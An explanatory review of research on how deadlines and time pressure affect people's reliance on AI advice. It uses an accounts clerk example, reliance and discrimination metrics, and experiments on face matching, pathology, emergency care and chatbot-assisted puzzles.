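# How fear, urgency, peer pressure and fatigue affect human judgment of AI outputs

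## Reliance on an AI output and how to tell when it is misplaced

Reliance on AI means acting on an automated system's output, which may be an answer, a recommendation, a warning or a proposed action. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in cockpits and control rooms, where autopilots and alarm systems had taken over work that crews once did by hand. Computer scientists have since studied it in systems that give advice on diagnoses, loans, criminal cases and written text. In most of these settings, a person decides whether to accept, change or reject the output. That person is often tired, behind schedule, worried or watched by a manager, and any of these conditions might affect the decision.

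A hypothetical accounts clerk has sixty invoices left to process at 4:40 on a Friday afternoon, twenty minutes before the bank's cut-off. Her company uses an AI system that reads each invoice and recommends paying or holding it. The system recommends paying one from a regular supplier whose account number changed last week. A ten-minute phone call to the supplier would establish whether the change is genuine, but she does not have time to make it and clear the queue, so she pays the invoice.

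It is harder than it looks to say whether she made a mistake. If a fraudster changed the account number, the company has lost the money, but if the supplier simply moved to another bank, nobody will think about the payment again. At twenty to five she didn't know which had happened, and her action was the same in either case.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust in a system is different from reliance on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See in treating trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer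 can record it without asking anyone how they feel. The clerk could have a low opinion of the invoice software and still pay because it is twenty to five. Similarly, a customer may distrust her bank's adviser but conclude that following the advice is her best option, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular suggestion.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they trusted and relied on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a company survey showing that staff have become wary of a tool is weak evidence about whether they check its work.

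Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and over-trust is the attitude that matches it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring outputs that are right. Over-correction describes a movement: after an error, a warning or some pressure from above, people cut back their reliance further than the system's actual reliability justifies. (It overlaps with what researchers call algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even where it is good.)

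Automation bias, a narrower term, is the habit of using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong cue. For example, the clerk pays because the screen recommends payment, even though the suspicious account number is in the file. In an error of omission, she misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a duplicate invoice she would have caught by reading the invoices herself.

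*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, argued that attention explains much of the misplaced reliance on automation that might otherwise be put down to laziness or excessive faith in machines. Watching a reliable system takes attention and usually brings no visible benefit, so people shift their attention to other tasks. They watch the system even less when nothing goes wrong, because the shift then seems sensible, and somewhat more after they notice a failure. The review found this kind of complacency mainly where the automated task competed with other tasks for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice did not eliminate it. Some operators even looked at information that contradicted the automation and did not take it in.

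If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, the clerk's reliance on the software depends less on the clerk's opinion of it than on the other fifty-nine invoices competing for attention. Pressure at work usually means that more things compete for attention, so on their account automation bias should get worse under pressure even in people whose trust in the software has not changed. Their evidence came largely from people monitoring instruments and alarms, so applying it to someone reading a fluent paragraph from a language model is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

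### Judge, take advice, judge again

To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have done alone. The usual method comes from older psychology research on human advice, where the person who decides is the "judge" and the source of advice is the "advisor". The participant judges a case, sees the advice, then gives a final judgment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments, and 20 of them used this sequence.

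In a typical version, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, rated their confidence, saw the AI system's verdict and could then change their answer. Each correct answer earned 12 cents. The system was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was right on exactly half, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Half of the participants also saw which words had led to each verdict.

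The simplest thing to count in such an experiment is the switch rate, the share of first judgments that people change after seeing the advice. Where the judgment is a number, researchers use the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the clerk thinks a repair should cost $400, the system estimates $600 and she settles on $450, she has given the advice a weight of 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it. Both measures describe how far advice moves people, regardless of whether the advice was good, so a high switch rate can be good or bad.

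Bringing in correctness gives eight possible sequences, since the first judgment, the advice and the final judgment can each be right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues throw out the four in which the person and the AI system agree from the start, because nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whose view the person was following. That leaves four outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out as follows:

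- Correct AI reliance: the person starts out wrong, the advice is right, and she switches.
- Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance): she starts out wrong, the advice is right, and she stays put.
- Correct self-reliance: she starts out right, the advice is wrong, and she stays put.
- Over-reliance: she starts out right, the advice is wrong, and she switches.

Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios from these. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched when switching would have been correct. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they refused to switch when refusing would have been correct.

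$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct switches to right advice}}{\text{all cases: first judgment wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{all cases: first judgment right, advice wrong}}$$

A perfect judge scores 100% on both RAIR and RSR. In the hotel experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict scored 29.59% on RAIR and 71.87% on RSR. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants were largely able to recognize wrong advice and rely on themselves, but relied too little on correct advice.

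That reading seems too generous. An RSR of 71.87% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.13% of the time. They switched to right advice 29.59% of the time. Somebody who ignored the content of the reviews and changed her answer at random in 29% of disagreements would produce nearly the same pair of numbers. The high RSR reflects a general reluctance to switch, and there is hardly any sign in these figures that participants could tell the good advice from the bad. With the highlighted words the picture improves a little: people switched to right advice 38.87% of the time and to wrong advice 30.55% of the time, so a gap of about one and a half points grew to about eight. (Their ratings of trust, meanwhile, stood at 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, on a scale of seven.)

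If both ratios rise, people have got better at telling right advice from wrong, but if one rises and the other falls, they may only have become more or less willing to switch. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a pattern like the second. Explanations that included worked examples raised correct switches compared with explanations that listed the important features, but lowered correct refusals compared with no explanation. The ranges of uncertainty were wide, and the one for switches ran from under one percentage point to more than thirty.

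There are some reasons to be careful about applying results from this design to office work. By Raees and Papangelis's count, 20 of their 22 studies used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise, and 7 used a simulated AI system. The design also drops cases of initial agreement, which may be the ones people check least carefully. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI system's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning.

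The clerk sees the invoice and the AI recommendation together, without first recording her own verdict. Experiments that require participants to commit to an answer first might protect them from automation bias and so understate it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, showing some the AI recommendation from the start and others only after they had made their own prediction. They found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. But in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the data and found that the best attainable performance differed between the two arrangements, so the null result may need another look.

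### One hundred invoices

Suppose the system recommends 100 invoices for payment, and 80 of the recommendations are right. Three clerks each review all 100. The first has a quiet morning, the second is rushing to meet the bank's cut-off, and the third has been suspicious of everything since paying a fraudulent invoice last week.

| | Accepts, output right | Accepts, output wrong | Rejects, output right | Rejects, output wrong | Good decisions |
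|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |
| Rushed | 76 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 82 |
| Over-correcting | 50 | 4 | 30 | 16 | 66 |

A good decision here is either accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one. The rush did almost no harm if we count only good decisions (the last column), with 82 against 84. The number of outputs each clerk accepted (80, 90 and 54) suggests that the rushed clerk relies too much on the AI and the suspicious one too little. Both conclusions are true but incomplete.

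How often a person accepts an AI's outputs only loosely limits how accurate her decisions can be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI system that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Her accuracy is 100% if she overrides exactly the wrong outputs and 33.3% if she overrides only right ones. For the hundred invoices, a clerk who accepts 80 could make between 60 and 100 good decisions. The calm clerk's 84 is only a little above the middle of that range.

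Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is different from readiness to accept outputs. Suppose a clerk accepts 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones when calm, but 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones when rushed. Rushing makes her readier to accept both kinds, but it also makes her worse at telling them apart, because the gap between the two rates shrinks from 50 points to 25.

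Psychologists have a standard way to pull these apart, called signal detection theory. Imagine that each invoice gives the clerk an impression of soundness, that right outputs make a better impression on average, and that she accepts whatever clears her personal bar. Readiness to accept is how low she sets the bar. Discrimination is how far apart the average impressions of right and wrong outputs lie, and the theory measures it in standard deviations as

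$$d' = z(\text{share of right outputs accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong outputs accepted})$$

where *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two apart at all. The calm clerk's *d′* is 1.53, the rushed clerk's 1.12 and the suspicious clerk's 1.16.

One can then ask what would have happened if the rush had only lowered the bar. A clerk with the calm clerk's eye who relaxed until she accepted 76 right outputs would have let through about 11 wrong ones, for a total of 85 good decisions. That is slightly better than calm! The system is right most of the time, so a bit of leniency pays. The rushed clerk let through 14, and the three extra bad payments come from seeing less clearly. The suspicious clerk's trouble is mostly of the opposite kind. With an undamaged eye and her high bar she would have made about 68 good decisions, and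 she made 66, so nearly all of her drop from 84 is plain unwillingness to accept. (The exact figures depend on the normal curve, which is an assumption. The direction doesn't depend on it much.)

For any influence on a reviewer, such as a deadline, a frightening headline or a tenth hour on shift, we need to know whether it changes how readily she accepts AI outputs and whether it changes how well she tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. The two effects need different remedies. Telling a rushed clerk to be more sceptical would make her accept fewer outputs, but it wouldn't make her any better at recognising which ones are wrong.

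People can also seem to judge AI advice better when they have only become more willing to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people follow advice more often, and there was no evidence that this effect depended on whether the advice was right. When a system is usually correct, following its advice more often tends to raise the overall share of appropriate reliance.

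Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure this distinction. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI system when the two disagree. They then compare her with two ideal judges. Both use all the available information perfectly, but the second has to accept the same share of AI recommendations as she does. The difference in score between the two ideal judges is *reliance loss*, the loss from accepting too many or too few recommendations overall. The difference between the second ideal judge and the actual person is *discrimination loss*, the loss from accepting the wrong ones. If we apply this method to the hundred invoices and assume the ideal judge knows every answer, the calm clerk has no reliance loss, because she accepts 80 outputs and 80 are right. Her sixteen bad decisions are all discrimination loss, because the 80 outputs she accepts are not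 the same 80 that are right.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. In that experiment, explanations improved people's answers when the AI system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agree that participants accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal judge would have, but find that this reduced their performance very little. The large loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Fitting the ideal judge to the same data being studied inflates that loss, because it makes the ideal judge look better than any real judge could be. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser, more modest ideal and report that their conclusions held. If they are right, making these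 participants trust the system less would have helped very little.

Counting good decisions treats every mistake as equal, but the company would not. If paying a bad invoice costs $1,000 and wrongly holding a good one costs $50 in phone calls and annoyance, the calm clerk's mistakes cost $8,400, the rushed clerk's $14,200, and the suspicious clerk's $5,500. The suspicious clerk, with 66 good decisions, is then the best of the three, and it isn't clear that she has over-corrected. Her mistakes cost less than the calm clerk's whenever a bad payment costs more than five and a half times as much as a needless hold. Judging whether a level of reliance is excessive or deficient therefore requires some estimate of what the errors cost.

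### When a check is worth its cost

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on why explanations of AI advice so seldom improve decisions, reports a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. This definition judges a decision by its outcome. The paper also considers judging the strategy, or whether the person's way of deciding was a good one given what they could know. The second standard is fairer to someone under a deadline, and a short calculation is most of what is needed to apply it.

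Let *p* be the probability that the AI output is right, *d* the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* the cost of checking. A check saves money only if the output is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, and only if the check catches it. So checking pays when

$$(1 - p)\cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose the system is right on 95% of invoices, a phone call catches 60% of the bad ones, and a bad payment costs $1,000. A call then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000, or $30. On a quiet morning, a ten-minute call costs the company perhaps $10 of the clerk's time, so she should make it. At 4:40 p.m., the same call would make several other invoices miss the cut-off and incur late fees. She should not make the call if those fees bring its cost to $50.

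People seem to reason roughly like this. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which participants weighed the mental effort of checking against what they would gain from it. They relied on the AI less blindly when a mistake would hurt, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when it wouldn't, such as misjudging the mood of a tweet. Greater reliance under time pressure may therefore be a sensible response when checking is harder, and is not in itself evidence that judgment has broken down.

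The rule ignores the chance that a check leads someone to reject a good output. If the call wrongly stops a valid payment 2% of the time and each such stop costs $500, the value of the call falls from $30 to about $20. The rule also treats *d* as fixed, though a hurried check is presumably a worse one. If rushing halves the clerk's chance of catching a fraud, the call is worth $15, before counting the extra cost of her time. She also has to guess *p*. After months without a visible error, she may put it at 99%, which would lower her estimate of the call's value to $6.

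The *p* in the rule is the chance that the AI is right about the particular invoice in hand. When a call costs $50, the break-even point is an accuracy of about 92%. Above that, the clerk should let the payment go, and below it she should call despite the deadline. Most of the sixty invoices are probably above it, but one with a newly changed account number may well not be. If only 70% of such invoices are genuine, the call is worth $180, and she should have made it at twenty to five and let a routine invoice wait until Monday. Saving checks for the cases that look wrong takes discrimination, which the rushed clerk in the table had lost. Her system was also less accurate. It was right only 80% of the time, so an average check was worth $120 and she should have made it even at a cost of $50.

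But suppose the ordinary figures hold and the clerk reasonably approves 200 unremarkable invoices without checking them, because the payment run closes at five on a Friday. On a quiet day, checking each invoice would have cost $10 and saved $30, so the deadline costs the company about $4,000 in expected value. If moving the run to Monday would cost less than that, whoever set the deadline made a mistake.

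## Deadlines and time pressure

A deadline could hurry the accounts clerk in at least three ways. Her software might show her each invoice for only two seconds, which gives her a poor look at it, but then let her think for as long as she likes. It might keep the invoice on screen but move to the next one after thirty seconds, whether or not she has decided. Or it might set no limit for each invoice, as on her Friday afternoon, when she could have spent ten minutes on one but had fifty-nine others to get through before the bank's cut-off.

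Researchers use "time pressure" for all three of these conditions, though they affect people differently. A short viewing time limits the evidence a person can take in. A response deadline limits her time to think and check. Someone who feels hurried can choose where to save time, so she can still spend longer on an invoice that looks odd. Most offices resemble the third condition, but most of the experiments below use one of the first two.

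### Two predictions

People facing a deadline have less time to spare for checking AI outputs, and the checks they do make are usually worse. They will therefore probably check less and accept more outputs, both right and wrong.

Anchoring is the pull that the first piece of information has on a later judgment, even when that information is arbitrary. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it, which takes effort. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which hurried people stopped adjusting sooner. If that is right, a person in a hurry ends up closer to whichever answer came first, which may be the AI's or her own.

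A deadline could affect whether people accept an AI's answer by leaving them less time to check it or by making them rely more on the first answer they consider (anchoring). If the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, both effects should raise acceptance. If people form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, having less time to check should still raise acceptance, but anchoring should make them keep their original view. Laboratory studies usually ask for the person's own answer first, so they may miss some of the effect of a deadline on workers who see the AI's answer from the start.

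### Two seconds to look at a face

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people in the United States to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 78 pairs in three blocks, with the photographs shown for 2 seconds in one block, 5 in another and 10 in the third. Participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. They gave a first answer and rated their confidence, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3% of the time.

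| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for first answers follow by arithmetic from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

The system's verdict helped at every viewing time, and more at two seconds than at ten. People also changed their answers more often at two seconds. Both differences were statistically significant, and Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the system.

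Hua and colleagues point out a simpler reason for the extra changes. People who see two faces for only two seconds make more mistakes, so they disagree more often with a system that is nearly always right and have more occasions to change their minds. Dividing the share of answers changed by the share of first answers that were wrong gives about 48% at two seconds, 49% at five and 46% at ten. This estimate is rough because it ignores the few pairs on which the system was wrong, but it suggests that people gave way in about half of their disagreements with the system, regardless of how long they had looked.

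Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when they had less time to look, but the results did not clearly support this. After a wrong verdict, accuracy dropped by 44% of its starting level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. These differences lean in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance (*p* = .29). The system made only two errors in each block, which left 258 judgments for each viewing time, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. On the same pairs, accuracy before and after advice taken together did fall significantly as viewing time got shorter. More of the system's errors may therefore have gone uncaught at two seconds even if the system misled no more people, because someone who makes the same mistake as the system from the start cannot catch it.

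This was also their second attempt. An earlier experiment with an easier face test found an effect in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues suspect that participants did so well unaided that the system could add little. To their credit, they preregistered both experiments and reported both, but only one of the two found a significant effect.

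Anyone who accepted every verdict from the system would have scored 92.3%, while participants scored 78% to 80% with its help. They knew how accurate it was but still overruled it, mostly when it was right. In this task, time pressure that made people more likely to accept its verdicts would have improved their results.

In the experiment, the faces disappeared before the advice appeared, so participants could not check the advice however long the viewing time, and the results are not direct evidence about checking. Passport officers can look again, but their time pressure is different because they have a queue to clear. Hua and colleagues mention target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger and cite research in which an overall time limit did more harm than a limit on each case.

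### Ten seconds with a slide

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable if the share is too low. They do it by eye and often disagree. In one experiment, 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the share in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated it again for the same images, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was a real one, accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the others.

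Two papers report this experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Both have the same number of participants, average errors and counts of changed decisions, so they are one piece of evidence. The later paper adds an analysis of anchoring.

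To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight on advice:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

It also runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. (The 2024 paper has 0.49 and 0.55.) Here the advice was visible from the start, so the result matches both predictions.

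Some of the rise may have nothing to do with the advice, however. Suppose a pathologist estimates the share at 40% in the first round, the AI estimates 60%, and she ignores the AI but happens to say 35% the next time. Her reliance score is still 5/30, or 0.17. Estimates made in ten seconds are probably less consistent, and that alone would raise the score. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. That model has a similar weakness, because a less reliable first estimate predicts the final one less well even if the advice has no more influence.

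Wrong advice reversed correct judgments equally often with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues used a 25% share of tumour cells as the threshold that matters for treatment, and counted the cases in which someone had been on the correct side of it alone but moved to the wrong side after wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without. They report that these mistakes were larger under the countdown, on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth against 19.4, but they give no significance test for the difference. It could well be noise, since there were only 19 cases in each group and the errors varied widely within each.

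Estimates also improved with AI help. The average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Pathologists with ten seconds and the AI did better on average than those with no time limit and no AI, although practice may have contributed, since the AI round always came second. The countdown affected reliance no more than experience did. Each step up in seniority, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a reliance score about 0.06 lower.

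In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers play drone operators who must decide whether to attack. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds per decision, with or without an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where the attack was plainly justified, 2% where it was plainly wrong, and 60% where it would kill enemies but put civilians or infrastructure at risk. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of either the time limit or the AI on those choices.

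Participants felt slightly less responsible when hurried. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 70.8 with four seconds to choose and 73.3 with fifteen. The AI made a larger difference, with ratings averaging 75.2 without it and 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of the time limit as support for the idea that time pressure can lead to over-reliance, but it is weak evidence for that. They don't report how often people followed the recommendation, and people may feel less responsible simply because they had little time to choose.

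Older research on automation is also inconclusive about the effect of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Stephen Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage, and Salatino and colleagues report that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both descriptions could be true, since people can rely on a system less when rushed and still accept many of its errors. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder studied pilots flying into ice, who have to work out what is happening to the aircraft and act on it quickly. Salatino and colleagues cite that study as evidence that automated support can reduce errors.

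### Whose answer came first

Anchoring would explain some of the disagreement between these results if the experimenters had shown the advice at different moments. Two experiments on AI advice differed in this way. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' performance and showed them an AI prediction at the start. Participants with more time moved further away from the wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues (2023) gave people spatial reasoning and counting tasks and showed the AI's recommendation after they had given a first answer. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), participants with more time were more willing to drop their first answer and accept the AI's.

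So extra time reduced reliance in one experiment and increased it in the other, and in both it helped people move away from the answer they started with. A shortage of time for checking would not alone produce that reversal. But the comparison is imperfect because the experiments differed in task as well as order, and Swaroop and colleagues describe Cao's results as mixed, with reliance rising or falling depending on the task and on when in the decision the time pressure began.

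Swaroop and colleagues varied when participants saw the AI's recommendation within a single task. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens based on symptoms and treatment rules. Some saw the recommendation straight away, some saw it only after giving their own answer, some had no help, and some had a random mixture of all three. To create pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen, one for the session and one to urge participants to finish each puzzle within a certain time. The clocks come closer than a vanishing photograph to reproducing the hurry the clerk feels.

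In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the clocks. With the clocks, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster and accepted more wrong advice than people in the other arrangements. Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference without the clocks. Mastrianni and colleagues note that accuracy under time pressure was still similar across the arrangements. If so, showing the recommendation first saved time with little or no loss of accuracy even though people accepted more wrong advice, which can happen when most of the advice is good.

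An earlier, smaller experiment with 159 people switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. The clocks changed people's behaviour when they first appeared, but people then kept behaving in much the same way after the clocks were removed. The effect of a deadline may therefore continue after the deadline is gone. In the studies of faces and tissue samples, the same people worked both with little time and with more. If some of them carried their hurried habits into the slower half, the comparison would make the effect of time pressure look smaller than it is.

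One remedy is to withhold the AI's advice until the person has committed to an answer. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which this made people accept less advice, whether or not it was right, and find the systems less useful. The delay may therefore not help people tell good advice from bad. It also takes time, which is scarce under a deadline.

Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely on the AI in the second. Their exploratory analysis suggested that these people would do better if the system slowed them down by asking for their own answer before showing its advice. People who did not over-rely already outperformed both the AI alone and people working without help. A system could in principle identify over-reliant users and time its advice accordingly, but the experiment did not test this.

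Choosing when to show AI advice is harder in an emergency room, where information arrives gradually. Mastrianni and colleagues played recordings of 12 simulated cases, based on real injured children, to 35 doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems. Participants had to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery before the recording ended, after about a minute and a half, or within the next 30 seconds. In some cases a display collected the findings as they came in, and in others it also showed a recommendation after the recording ended. Three-quarters of the recommendations were correct.

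The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the findings and recommendations as with no AI support. But in a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation (134 of 408), participants had answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared. In about half of all decisions, they had picked an initial answer before they heard the results of the physical examination.

Participants who were still answering when the recommendation appeared seldom changed their answers. In 66 instances, a participant had chosen a wrong answer before a right recommendation appeared, and switched to the right one in only 15. In 31 instances, a participant had chosen a right answer before a wrong recommendation appeared, and switched to the wrong one in 2. These clinicians were therefore more selective than the hotel-review judges of the previous section, who switched about as often to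 wrong advice as to right. But they left a lot of good advice unused. Anchoring on their own answers could explain this, as could confident experts' distrust of a new machine, and 12 of the 35 said that they had ignored the recommendations. Every participant worked under the time limit, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of expertise.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe a dilemma for designers of such systems. An early recommendation can still influence the team's decisions, but it is based on less information and will be wrong more often. By the time the system has enough information to be reliable, the doctors may have already decided.

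### Right and wrong advice in a hurry

To test whether a deadline makes people worse at telling right advice from wrong, and not just more or less ready to accept it, an experiment has to give them plenty of wrong advice. In the three studies in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants solved seven puzzles, each designed to bring a tempting wrong answer to mind before the right one. They could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) shown beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer about half the time and the right answer otherwise, with a short explanation either way.

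Participants in the first study were under no time pressure. Of the 359 people who came to a university laboratory to solve puzzles, 238 could consult a chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with it solved 71.0% where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 against 65, even though it was wrong about half the time.

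Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that the chatbot lowered accuracy when it was wrong. But the 79.8% figure overstates its influence. The chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own, so some participants would have given it anyway, and Shaw and Nave did not record what people thought before they opened the chat. The rates also don't measure how much scrutiny anyone applied, since a person might read the explanation carefully and find it convincing.

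The second study added a deadline of 30 seconds per puzzle for 228 of its 485 participants. The other 257 had no limit. All participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was picked at random. On that puzzle, the deadline cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. On the puzzles with the chatbot available, the share fell from 51.9% to 38.9%.

In Shaw and Nave's study, a deadline lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points without a chatbot and 13 with one. Good advice from the chatbot helped people with or without a deadline, but it barely reduced the deadline's effect. Shaw and Nave argue that an accurate AI does reduce the harm from time pressure. They point out that, under the deadline and with an accurate chatbot, people who used it at least twice got 71.3% right, while those who used it once or not at all got 34.0% right. But people chose how much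 to use it, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

People under the deadline opened the chat slightly less often, on 49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%. Once they had opened it, they followed its advice as follows:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formula. Even without a time limit, participants could barely tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. Under the deadline, they followed the bad ones slightly more often than the good. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the deadline made people less willing to accept right advice, hardly changed their willingness to accept wrong advice, and eliminated their slight ability to tell the two apart.

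The deadline's apparent effect may be misleading. Shaw and Nave found no statistically significant difference in pattern between the two groups (*p* = .10). The same formula gives 0.62 for the first study and 0.31 for the unhurried, unpaid group in the third, so the gap between groups without a deadline was larger than the drop the deadline seems to have caused. Shaw and Nave also counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out before the person answered. If they counted it as a failure to follow the advice too, the deadline would have lowered both rates automatically, and acceptance of wrong advice may have gone up among people who did answer.

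In these studies, the effect of time pressure on acceptance depended on how people received the advice. Time pressure modestly increased acceptance when the advice was visible from the start, as it was for the pathologists and for the alien doctors who saw it first. In the face study, people answered before seeing the advice, and they gave way in about the same share of disagreements at every viewing time. In the chatbot study, people had to type a question and read a reply while a clock ran, and under time pressure they sought advice slightly less often and followed correct advice less. Anchoring explains the first two results fairly well. The third probably occurred because asking for help takes time. The pathologists' situation is the closest match to that of the clerk, whose software puts "pay" next to each invoice before she has read it, and their results suggest that a deadline would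 make her somewhat readier to pay.

There is less evidence on discrimination, but more of it points to harm from time pressure than to no effect. In the face experiment, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that people gave up a wrong answer for right advice about half the time at both two seconds and ten. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice 44% of the time at two seconds and 31% at ten. The gap between the two rates would then be around 6 points at two seconds, compared with around 17 at ten. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. The pathologists, however, switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without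 it, and the differences in the face and chatbot experiments could each be due to chance. Still, people in a hurry have less evidence and less time to judge advice, so time pressure probably does some harm to discrimination even where it doesn't change how often they accept advice.

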